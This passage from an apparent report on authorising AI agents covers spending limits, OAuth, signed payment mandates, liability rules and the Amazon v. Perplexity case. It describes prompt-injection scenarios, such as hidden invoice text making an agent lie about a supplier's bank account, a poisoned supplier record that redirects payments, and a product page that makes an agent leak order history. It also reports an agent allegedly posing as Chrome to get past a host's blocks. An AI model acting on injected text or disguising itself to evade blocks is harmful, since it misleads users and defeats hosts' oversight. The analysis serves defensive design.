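Effect contracts can include harm to hosts, which brings an allowlist closer to a test of harm. An airline's contract for holding a seat could state that the call removes one seat from sale. A grant limited to one seat would then stop the traveller's agent from holding six, whichever tool it used. The scheme also lets an agent have standing permission to read files or make reversible changes, but it requires fresh human approval for payments, disclosures and physical actions.

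The grant is still a list written in advance, however, so in Kaplow's terms it is a rule about consequences, not a standard. The test does not measure anyone's loss. It would stop the agent from sending a copy of the invoice to the owner's accountant, which harms nobody. It would also allow a $480 payment to Harbour Print for printing that never took place. A court would instead ask what the owner lost and who had been careless.

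### Harmless steps that combine into harm

Checking one call at a time can let agents exceed a limit on the whole task. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user gets two items. Retries cause the same problem. If the bank does not respond to the payment to Harbour Print, the agent may send it again without knowing that the first one went through.

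The remedy is a shared record in which money is set aside before each payment. With a $500 limit and $480 set aside, a second payment of more than $20 would fail. The first payment must count as spent until the bank confirms that the payment did not happen. An attacker could still divide a large theft into many small tasks, each with its own limit, so Wei and Xiong add a limit on each user's total spending across all tasks. If each task spends its full $5 and the user's limit is $50, the eleventh task is refused.

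Money is easy to add up, but it is harder to see how other kinds of access combine. Suppose one agent maintains the supplier records and another pays invoices to the accounts listed there. Neither can pay a stranger alone. But an injection that reaches the first agent can make it replace Harbour Print's account number with the attacker's, and the second agent will then pay the attacker. This would also defeat the Progent rule that restricts payments to approved suppliers.

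Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for such links before anyone deploys the agents. His method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It then scores each link by how far apart the agents' resources are in the company's structure. For two resources the distance is

*F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

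where *F* runs from 1 to 2 according to sensitivity, and *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. If that unit is the whole company, *D* is 0 and the distance is at least 0.5. If it is a single department one level down, *D* is 1 and the distance is at most 0.25. The link takes the largest distance among the relevant resources, and the company investigates links above a threshold it chooses.

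A threshold of 0.5 would flag a link between finance and engineering but miss the two agents in the example if both worked only within finance. Parisel leaves interactions at a shared resource to ordinary access controls. Lowering the threshold would include these interactions, but also many links that never cause harm, because the method maps what agents could do together, regardless of how likely they are to do it.

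*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved problems: limits on combined actions, and enforcement while an agent is running. A limit on each user's total actions cannot stop many users' agents from together overloading one website.

### Effects that nobody modelled

An effect contract doesn't protect against effects it leaves out. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. To catch such changes, Wei and Xiong tie each contract to one version of a service and block any call without a current contract. This also blocks harmless calls to services that have not published one.

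Only the service's operator, or an auditor it has authorised, may sign the contract. The host therefore describes its own behaviour, and if the description is wrong, the guarantee fails without warning. Wei and Xiong have specified this system but have not measured it in use. They cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. About 41% exposed tools without authentication. Operators that do not yet check who is using their tools are unlikely to publish accurate contracts soon.

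Some attacks work without a forbidden call. Shi and colleagues say Progent does not protect against attacks that stay within the access a task needs or attacks that change only what the agent writes. The hidden text in the invoice could lead the agent to tell the owner that Harbour Print has confirmed its new bank account. If she believed this and updated her supplier records, the payment would pass Progent's supplier rule and a CaMeL policy that trusts those records. An effect grant would also allow it if the software used the same records to identify the account's holder. She would then have to try to recover the $480 from the attacker, her bank or the agent's operator, whose terms probably limit what it owes her.

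## Delegated credentials and agent payments

When the traveller's agent contacts the airline, the airline cannot tell whether she sent it or set a $150 limit. To prove these things, the agent needs a credential, a piece of data that establishes identity or permission and that the airline can check itself. In payments, such credentials also help determine who bears the loss when an agent overspends.

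### Passwords and tokens

The simplest way for a traveller to give an agent access to her airline account is to give it her password. The airline then sees an ordinary login by the traveller. The agent can do everything she can, and she can revoke its access only by changing the password, which also locks out any other program that uses it.

OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets her keep the password to herself. The agent's software sends her to the airline's own login page, where she signs in and sees what access the agent wants. If she agrees, the airline issues a *token*, a string of data that the software attaches to each later request. In readable form, it might contain:

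```
user:     traveller 4821
agent:    RebookBot
scope:    read bookings, change bookings
expires:  Thursday 12:00
```

The *scope* is the kind of access the token gives. This agent's scope lets it change bookings but not spend the traveller's loyalty points. But scopes tend to be broad. Permission to change bookings covers both a $40 change and a $900 one, so enforcing the $150 limit requires either an OAuth extension that carries such details or a separate check.

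The traveller can revoke the token before Thursday without changing her password, but some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token keeps working there until it expires. Many services therefore issue tokens that last an hour or less. Anyone who steals a token can use it unless the service ties it to a secret key that only the agent's software holds.

Suppose the traveller's agent asks a second agent to search for seats. If the first agent passes on its own token, the second can change bookings too, and the airline will record any changes under the first agent's name. With an OAuth extension called token exchange, the first agent can use its token to get another that identifies both agents and only allows reading bookings. At each handover, the airline should refuse to issue a token with wider access than the one being exchanged.

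### Proving whom an agent acts for

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for establishing who a user is. A host could then verify that a visitor is an AI agent acting for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

The user gives the agent a signed credential that lists the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, the contexts in which they apply, and information about the user. The signature links the credential to the user's digital identity, which could be as simple as an email account. If the agent adds a permission, the signature no longer matches and the host can reject the credential. Users would state permissions in ordinary language, and software would translate them into precise rules that people can audit, though the signature would still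 be valid if the software mistranslated a permission.

South and colleagues give the example of an agent buying a flight. They would have the booking service store the user's card and enforce her spending limit. If she instead typed her card number into the agent's instructions and told it to keep to a budget, the limit would depend on a model that an injected instruction could mislead.

The credential can also describe what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine site as the doctor. The site gives the agent a video assessment, which it cannot process, so it recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. If the credential had disclosed this limitation, the site could have asked a person to review the video. But the site would have to trust whoever described the agent's abilities, and an operator has a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

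The scheme makes harm easier to trace but somewhat reduces anonymity. It does not settle whether a host must admit an agent that a user has authorised, a question Amazon and Perplexity disputed in court.

### Where the standards stand

South and colleagues criticised the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, for offering optional access controls but no broader way to manage identity. MCP has since adopted OAuth as its main method of authorising agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Not every MCP server uses OAuth, though, as the 41% without authentication show.

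In the NIST draft, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They list existing standards that might help, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives identities to running programs. They plan to produce a practical guide based on a laboratory demonstration.

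That project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Hosts such as airlines will therefore have to wait, although they have the hardest problem, because they deal with agents sent by strangers and can't register them as a company registers its own. NIST received over 600 formal responses to the draft. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk, describes the project as still at the planning stage.

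In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group, announced a working group on how external agents authenticate themselves and act for users, along with work on payment standards. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the payments group, which is starting from two existing designs, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and Google's Agent Payments Protocol.

### Shoes for up to $120

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records a user's permission in signed documents called *mandates*. An *open* mandate sets limits on a purchase that the agent has yet to find. A *closed* mandate approves one particular purchase. Suppose a user tells her agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 by Friday. Based on the format in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, her open mandates would look roughly like this:

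```
open checkout mandate
    items     one pair: Strider size 9, red or blue
    shops     ShoeBarn, FootHall

open payment mandate
    amount    up to $120
    pay to    ShoeBarn, FootHall
    date      no later than Friday
    linked to the checkout mandate above
```

The purchase then takes place in five steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. A screen that no AI model controls shows them to the user, who approves them with, for example, a fingerprint.
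2. The agent finds a red pair for $115, and ShoeBarn signs a statement of the items and price.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase with its own key, which the open mandates name.
4. The user's digital wallet checks the amount, shop and date, then releases a payment token.
5. ShoeBarn checks the items, its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this purchase, and both issue signed receipts.

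All of these checks run in ordinary software. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. An injected instruction could still lead the agent to choose a bad pair of shoes, but only from the listed items and within the limit.

If the shoes cost $150, the wallet should refuse to release the token, and the agent would have to ask the user for a new mandate. The agent could spend $150 without that mandate only if something else had gone wrong.

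| How the agent spent $150 | What the signed records show | Who is in the weakest position |
|---|---|---|
| It used a card saved at the shop, without mandates | Nothing about a limit | The user, or the shop if it cannot prove she authorised the sale |
| The user approved a $150 mandate without noticing the figure | Permission for $150 | The user |
| The wallet failed to check the amount | A $120 limit and a $150 payment | The wallet |
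| It bought two $75 pairs with one mandate | Two payments, each under $120 | The operator or the wallet |

AP2 leaves a gap in the last case because it requires the shopping agent to avoid reusing a mandate but allows, and does not require, wallets to reject duplicates. A user who wants repeated purchases can set a total budget, but this works only if someone keeps a running total of what the agent has spent.

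Limits also need a common format. AP2 defines the maximum payment in cents, yet one example in its documentation gives it as 100.50, apparently in dollars. A wallet that treated this as cents would reject any payment over about a dollar.

### Who pays for the extra $30

Suppose the agent used a credit card saved at the shop and bought the shoes for $150. The user complains to the bank that issued the card. Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, limits her liability for unauthorised use to $50 or the amount taken before she notified the bank, whichever is less. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

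The agent had actual authority to spend $120. It may have had *apparent* authority to spend more, meaning authority that the shop could reasonably infer from the user's own conduct, such as saving her card there and sending an agent to use it. The shoes are also a benefit to her unless she returns them. Even if she wins on both points, she could owe the full extra $30 if only that amount was unauthorised, because it is below the $50 limit. The same would apply to the $31.43 that Fowler's agent spent on eggs, if he paid by credit card.

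A shop that had seen a $120 limit in a user's mandate could hardly argue that the agent had apparent authority to spend $150. But under AP2 the limit is in the payment mandate, which goes to the wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor. The shop needs only the checkout mandate. This hides the limit from a shop that might raise its price to match, but it also makes it harder to blame the shop for exceeding the limit.

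#### The shop and the operator

If the issuer accepts the complaint, it can take the money back from the shop through a *chargeback*. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a guide to agent purchases by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the shop then has to show that the cardholder authorised the purchase, which is difficult when she never visited the site. A shop without an accepted form of proof may block agents altogether. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that the shop usually pays for a disputed agent purchase unless it wins the dispute or an authenticated payment method shifts liability for fraud to the issuer. Chargeflow sells chargeback software to shops, so it has an interest in stressing their risk.

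The operator, whose agent made the mistake, is the hardest party to hold liable. Chargeflow found no rule that makes it liable, so the user would have to rely on her contract or on tort law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 terms cap liability at no less than $100, which would allow a $30 claim, but few people would sue over $30. An operator whose agents make a million such overcharges can therefore cost other people $30m while facing little legal risk from any one of them.

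#### Paying from a bank account

The user could be worse off if she paid by debit card. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, also protects against unauthorised transfers. She owes at most $50 if she reports the loss of her card within two business days, and at most $500 if she reports it later. If she does not report the problem within 60 days of her statement, her liability for transfers after that period has no limit.

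But a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her *access device*, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explain in an earlier guide. The term covers a card, a code or any other means the consumer can use to make transfers. If she lends her card to a relative to spend $120 and he spends $150, she owes the full $150. Her bank bears the loss only for transfers he makes after she has told it that he may no longer use the card. Revoking an agent's access in the agent's own settings might not be enough, because the notice has to reach the bank.

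Lawyers disagree about whether the same rule covers AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the question as largely settled. It says a user who hands over her credentials is responsible for what the recipient does with them, whether the recipient is a human or an AI. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes the question as open because Regulation E refers to a "person" and does not mention AI agents.

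For a shared password or card number, Goodwin's view seems more likely to prevail. If the agent is not a person, a court could treat it as the user's tool and the transfer as her own, so she would pay. If the relevant person is the company that operates the agent, the user would still pay because she gave that company her card details.

The answer is less clear for a token that only the agent can use, such as the tokens Visa offers that are bound to one agent. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as something that "may be used by the consumer" to make transfers. Because the user cannot use the agent's token herself, she could argue that she never handed over an access device and that the agent had no actual authority to pay more than her signed limit. The benefit she got from the shoes could still count against her.

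### What card networks and regulators have decided

Visa has gone furthest in assigning responsibility to the cardholder. It released its rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Chargeflow reports that, under the October edition, the company that provides the agent must verify the cardholder's identity and obtain her consent before storing her card details. Her instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may use only criteria she has set, and confirmation of each order must remain available for at least 120 days.

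Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. The rules cannot override federal law, so the $50 limit on her liability still applies if the use was unauthorised. If it was authorised, she bears the loss, although she can only set a limit and cannot fix the agent. Visa can disqualify an operator, but that does little to deter occasional mistakes.

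American Express has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. A network that pays for mistakes has a reason to measure each agent's error rate and exclude the worst agents. It can also spread a small loss over many customers.

TinyFish found that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for agent errors. Worldpay, a payment processor, likewise regards liability as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud (*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*). Most card rules developed in response to theft, but an agent that misunderstands "up to $120" has made a mistake without stealing anything.

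Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The UK Treasury has asked whether its rules on consent and liability need to change, but had not published a response by mid-November. The European Commission has proposed letting users choose whether to confirm every purchase, only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or none. Operators would still need the user's confirmation if a shop was paying them to recommend it. The proposal is not yet law, and it leaves national courts to decide whether a purchase is valid.

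OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November, requires biometric approval of every payment, which avoids much of the uncertainty about what a user authorised. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and purchases approved in advance, which would bring that uncertainty back.

### Permission records outside payments

AP2's designers suggest that mandates could authorise other kinds of action. Signing a permission is the easy part to copy. Card payments also have a loss that everyone can measure in dollars, and banks and networks that can move the money back. Other actions meet these conditions to different degrees:

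| Action | Can the host check a recorded limit? | Can someone cap the loss? | Can someone reverse the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an airline seat | Yes, one seat per passenger | Yes, by limiting seats and time | Yes, the airline can release it |
| Deleting customer records | Yes, if the database checks each command | Only roughly, because records differ in value | Only with a backup |
| Sending out a confidential file | Yes, if the host checks the file and recipient | No | No |

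Signed permissions work well for seat holds because the airline controls the whole system. It could accept a permission for one seat, refuse to hold the other five, and release the seat if the traveller objected. Signed permissions are poorly suited to confidential files because, although they could help the host block the wrong recipient, they are useful only as evidence once the file has been sent.

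Evidence can still make liability more effective. In the earlier worked example, an operator declined to buy a worthwhile check because hosts traced too few incidents to the operator. A credential that names the agent and its operator on each request could help hosts trace enough incidents to change that decision, even where no one can reverse the harm. Agents that log in with a user's password would remain just as hard to trace.

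When reversal is impossible, an intermediary could pay the victim from deposits operators make in advance. A large enough deposit would also give operators with little other money a reason to buy the check, but they might not be able to afford the deposit.

The intermediary would also need power over both sides. Card networks have it because banks and shops must accept their rules to take part. Most websites have no contract with the operators whose agents visit them, and no common body to judge their disputes. A marketplace that connects agents to business software could provide both by requiring operators and hosts to accept the same terms. The marketplace would then also help write the list of allowed actions, and could exclude an agent that both the user and the host were willing to accept.

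## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts

A signed credential can show a host that a user sent an agent, but it does not oblige the host to let the agent in. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because its shopping agent kept using customers' Amazon accounts, with the customers' permission, after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A district judge held that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well. An appeals court then lifted her order without deciding that question, because it found that the customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers.

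### Two statutes against unauthorised access

Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and CDAFA, the federal and Californian statutes against unauthorised computer access. Congress passed the forerunner of the CFAA in 1984, after a series of electronic break-ins. According to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which the digital rights group EFF and its allies filed in support of Perplexity, lawmakers were worried by *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A House committee called the film a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do.

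The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's note on the case, lists what Amazon had to show:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
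5. The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

CDAFA covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Its definition of access is also wider. It includes causing input to a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions (SCC Online, *AI assistant or user*, 2026).

### Power Ventures and Van Buren

Two earlier decisions gave different weight to a computer owner's objections under the CFAA. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook users had given a rival social network, Power, access to their accounts, and Power used it to send promotional messages through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Power had violated the CFAA. In a passage Wu quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*,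 the court reasoned that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. The users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, but his department's policy forbade searches for private purposes. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It treated access as a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may or may not enter a computer or a particular part of it. A bad reason for entering does not make permitted entry a crime under the CFAA. The Court warned that a broader reading of the statute would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

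*Power Ventures* suggests that the airline could bar the operator of the Boston traveller's agent by sending it a letter. *Van Buren* suggests that she does not violate anti-hacking law merely by breaking a rule about how she may use an account that is open to her. Neither decision settles whether banning one kind of software makes access through that software unauthorized. The Supreme Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers can limit authorized access, or whether contracts and policies can too.

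### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a shopper who is logged in to Amazon asks it to buy a kettle for under $40. EFF's brief and the appeals court's opinion describe roughly the following steps:

1. The browser, running on the shopper's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant, which runs inside the browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the shopper's request.
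3. AI systems on those servers work out the next step, such as opening a product page, and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the Assistant has placed the order. Perplexity's servers therefore receive screenshots of the pages and sometimes relevant browsing history. The screenshots can include the shopper's past orders if a page shows them. But according to EFF, those servers never contact Amazon, and the shopper's password stays on her device.

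Keeping the password there prevents anyone from stealing it from Perplexity, but the Assistant doesn't need the password to use the account. When the shopper logs in, Amazon gives her browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her on later visits. The Assistant works inside that logged-in session, so an injected instruction on a product page could lead it to misuse the account.

Browsers normally send websites a *user-agent string*, a short text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when the Assistant was active. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports Amazon's allegation that Comet misrepresented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon at first identified and blocked the Assistant anyway, but neither its blocks nor a cease-and-desist letter kept it out.

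### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case continues. Following *Power Ventures*, she thought Amazon was likely to win because the Assistant entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended it before it was due to start on 17 March.

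At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. According to Stockopedia, he suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. On that view, Perplexity would be a visitor separate from the user, and Amazon could refuse it entry.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed and cancelled the injunction on 4 August, in an opinion quoted at length in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and the court held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity is an organisation, but its servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court also rejected the argument that Perplexity had accessed Amazon through the Assistant. It held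 that the shopper had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity did not access it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

That last step is the most open to dispute, because the Assistant could be Perplexity's tool rather than the shopper's. Perplexity's systems decide what to click to carry out the shopper's request. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout, but Safari doesn't choose the product. The court accepted that no precedent fitted well. It relied partly on the *rule of lenity*, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's interpretation, shoppers might have been guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's systems.

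The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It observed that the earlier judges had mostly analysed authorisation and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. The question of authorisation in *Power Ventures* therefore arises only after a host has shown that the operator itself gained access.

The court rejected the CDAFA claim for the same reason, though Amazon had a better argument under this California statute because it covers causing access as well as accessing a computer. Perplexity's instructions lead the browser to send input to Amazon, which looks like causing access. The judges concluded that the shopper was still the one who accessed the computer or caused the access. A court could reasonably find that both the shopper and Perplexity caused it, since the order required both the shopper's request and Perplexity's instructions.

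#### Harm and public interest

Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. It argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price and would make shopping on Amazon worse. The court found this harm abstract, because customers who had chosen the Assistant would blame the Assistant. It also found little evidence for Amazon's cybersecurity warnings. It added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

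Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September. According to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), updated in late November, the case has returned to the district court. No court has yet made a final decision on any of Amazon's claims.

### The host's system and the user's tool

Amazon's argument about disclosure is stronger than its argument about the shopping experience. If an agent looks like a person using Chrome, Amazon can't give agents their own rate limit, ask for extra confirmation before a large order, or trace a pattern of mistakes to one operator. Disclosure would make these measures possible without preventing anyone from using an agent.

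But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed in the store, and it wanted the user-agent string so that it could block the Assistant. Perplexity therefore had little reason to identify its agent. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if a host could require it only by agreeing to admit agents that behave well, but neither statute sets that condition.

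Amazon also claims a broader right to decide who does business through its site. In a statement quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), its spokesperson said that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. The comparison fits an operator that sells Amazon's goods through its own service, but it fits less well when a customer with an Amazon account uses software to place her own order.

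Perplexity and its supporters argue that customers should be free to choose that software. EFF warns that if a toolmaker can be liable under the CFAA whenever a website objects, websites will have a veto over the tools people use to read them. It points out that anyone can view most Amazon pages without an account. That supports Perplexity's case when the Assistant compares kettles, but ordering one requires a login, and Amazon's lawsuit was about the pages behind that login.

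The dispute is also commercial. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle bypasses the sponsored ones. Amazon also has its own agent, "Buy for Me," which makes purchases on other retailers' sites for Amazon customers. As Wu argues, if any host could expose an operator to federal liability by objecting, other retailers could do the same to Amazon.

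Amazon's security concerns may be real even though it also has a commercial interest, since blocking Perplexity's agent can protect both its customers and its advertising revenue. The appeals court weighed the security evidence Amazon offered early in the case, and Amazon may still produce more.

### A presumption of authorisation

The August ruling depends heavily on where the software runs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, runs on its own virtual computer, not the user's. If that agent bought the kettle, a computer on the operator's side would contact Amazon, and *Power Ventures* might then apply. The court expressly left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

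Where logins are stored affects safety somewhat, because an operator with thousands of customers' logins on its servers is a more attractive target than one shopper's laptop. But the court did not rely on that difference, and the host would otherwise receive the same order in both cases.

Wu proposes asking whose task the agent was carrying out. If the task was the user's, a court would presume that the operator had inherited the user's authorisation, wherever the software ran. The host could rebut the presumption by identifying a particular access that served the operator's own ends, and the operator would then need the host's permission for that access.

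The idea comes from the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person has authority to do what that person asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. Wu also cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, in which a support company used automated tools to download Oracle's files for customers who were entitled to them. Oracle's terms prohibited that method, but the Ninth Circuit held that using it did not violate CDAFA, because the customers had permission to take the files.

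The two approaches give different results in some cases:

| What the agent does | August 2026 ruling | Wu's presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a kettle from the shopper's computer | The shopper accesses the host | The shopper's permission covers the operator |
| Buys the same kettle from the operator's server | Undecided | The shopper's permission covers the operator |
| Also copies 500 prices, through the shopper's browser, for the operator's own database | Uncertain, since the shopper's computer still contacts the host | The operator needs the host's permission for the copying |
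| Enters an account from the operator's server without any user's request | Undecided | There is no user's permission to inherit |

The presumption handles the second and third cases better than a location test. It might also explain the result in *Power Ventures*, because Power was promoting itself. However, the court relied on Facebook's refusal, not on Power's motive.

#### Mixed motives and misled agents

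The presumption would be harder to apply when an errand serves both the shopper and the operator. The operator might earn a commission on the kettle and keep the screenshots to improve its models. Wu would ask whether the operator's use of the session goes beyond what the shopper's command requires. A commission would probably not rebut the presumption, since the agent visits the same pages with or without it. It is less clear whether keeping the screenshots would. The agent needed to take them for the errand, so the operator may have misused the data without making any extra visit to the host.

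The host would also have to prove its case without knowing what the user asked for. If an agent opens 40 kettle pages, Amazon can count them but cannot tell whether a careful shopper wanted a long comparison or the agent's operator wanted the prices. Wu answers that hosts can analyse the requests they receive and obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit. Discovery is slow and expensive for a dispute over a few dozen pages. A signed record of the user's instructions, like those in agent payment systems, would let the host compare the visits with the task much sooner.

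A misled agent serves neither the user nor the operator. Suppose hidden text on a product page makes the Assistant open the shopper's order history and send it to a stranger. She never asked for that, so under agency law the act falls outside her instructions. But to rebut Wu's presumption, the host must connect the access to some aim of the operator's, and here it cannot. The operator would therefore keep the shopper's authorisation for an act she would have forbidden. That is defensible under a criminal statute, since nobody at the operator meant to intrude, but courts would have to use negligence or contract law, rather than the presumption, to decide who should pay for the leak.

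Wu's view of technical blocks is more contentious. He argues that Amazon's block did not close a gate in the *Van Buren* sense, because the shopper's login remained valid and Amazon had refused only her choice of software. But a host can have good reason to accept a customer and refuse her software, such as when the browser has a known flaw that lets thieves take over accounts. Under Wu's rule, an operator that disguised the unsafe browser would still have the customer's authorisation under the CFAA, and the host would have to rely on other law.

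### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit considered only the first of the five things Amazon had to show under the CFAA. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims".

A finding that the operator did not access the host therefore does not mean that the agent may do anything. If the Assistant orders ten kettles and the shopper returns nine, the August ruling identifies her as the person who accessed Amazon, but it does not settle whether she, Amazon or Perplexity should pay for the wasted deliveries. That depends on Amazon's returns policy, Perplexity's terms and whether anyone was careless.

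#### Contracts and customers

The court said in a footnote that its decision did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Amazon has since relied more on contract. Constantin reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's computers did contact its own, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

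But a contract binds only those who agree to it. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an analysis from the privacy association IAPP, argues that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its users and not to companies such as Perplexity. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had accepted the terms, or find another claim, such as wrongfully inducing customers to break them. Contract claims can succeed against a company that did agree. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public profiles was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

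Amazon's clearest contractual claim is against its own customers. It can close a shopper's account for using an agent, but according to Wu, nothing in the record suggests that it has done so to any user of the Assistant. Amazon has an obvious reason to keep these customers, since they are trying to buy things from it.

The August ruling could also make those customers more exposed under the CFAA. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users, since the court identified them as the ones who gained access. *Van Buren* gives a shopper a good defence while her account remains open, because she is still allowed to access the system. Her defence would be weaker if Amazon closed the account and she sent an agent back in under another name.

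Suing users would also split Amazon's losses into small amounts. If 10,000 shoppers' agents each cost Amazon $5, the total loss is $50,000, but the loss from each shopper is far below the $5,000 minimum. Perplexity is the only party whose product is involved in all of those losses, but the ruling makes it harder to hold Perplexity liable under this statute.

#### Blocking and other claims

Amazon can block an agent it recognises without a court's help. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse uses these details from secure storage without being able to see them.

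The block gives Amazon much of what it sought from the injunction, but only while it works. If Meta disguised Muse, a court might have to decide what counts as a gate, a question *Van Buren* left open. Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that the Ninth Circuit did not rule on, including claims under the federal ban on circumventing technical barriers to copyrighted material. Trespass to chattels is another, but in California Amazon would need evidence of actual or threatened harm to its computers, and an agent buying one kettle may load no more pages than the shopper would.

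#### Agents with less direction

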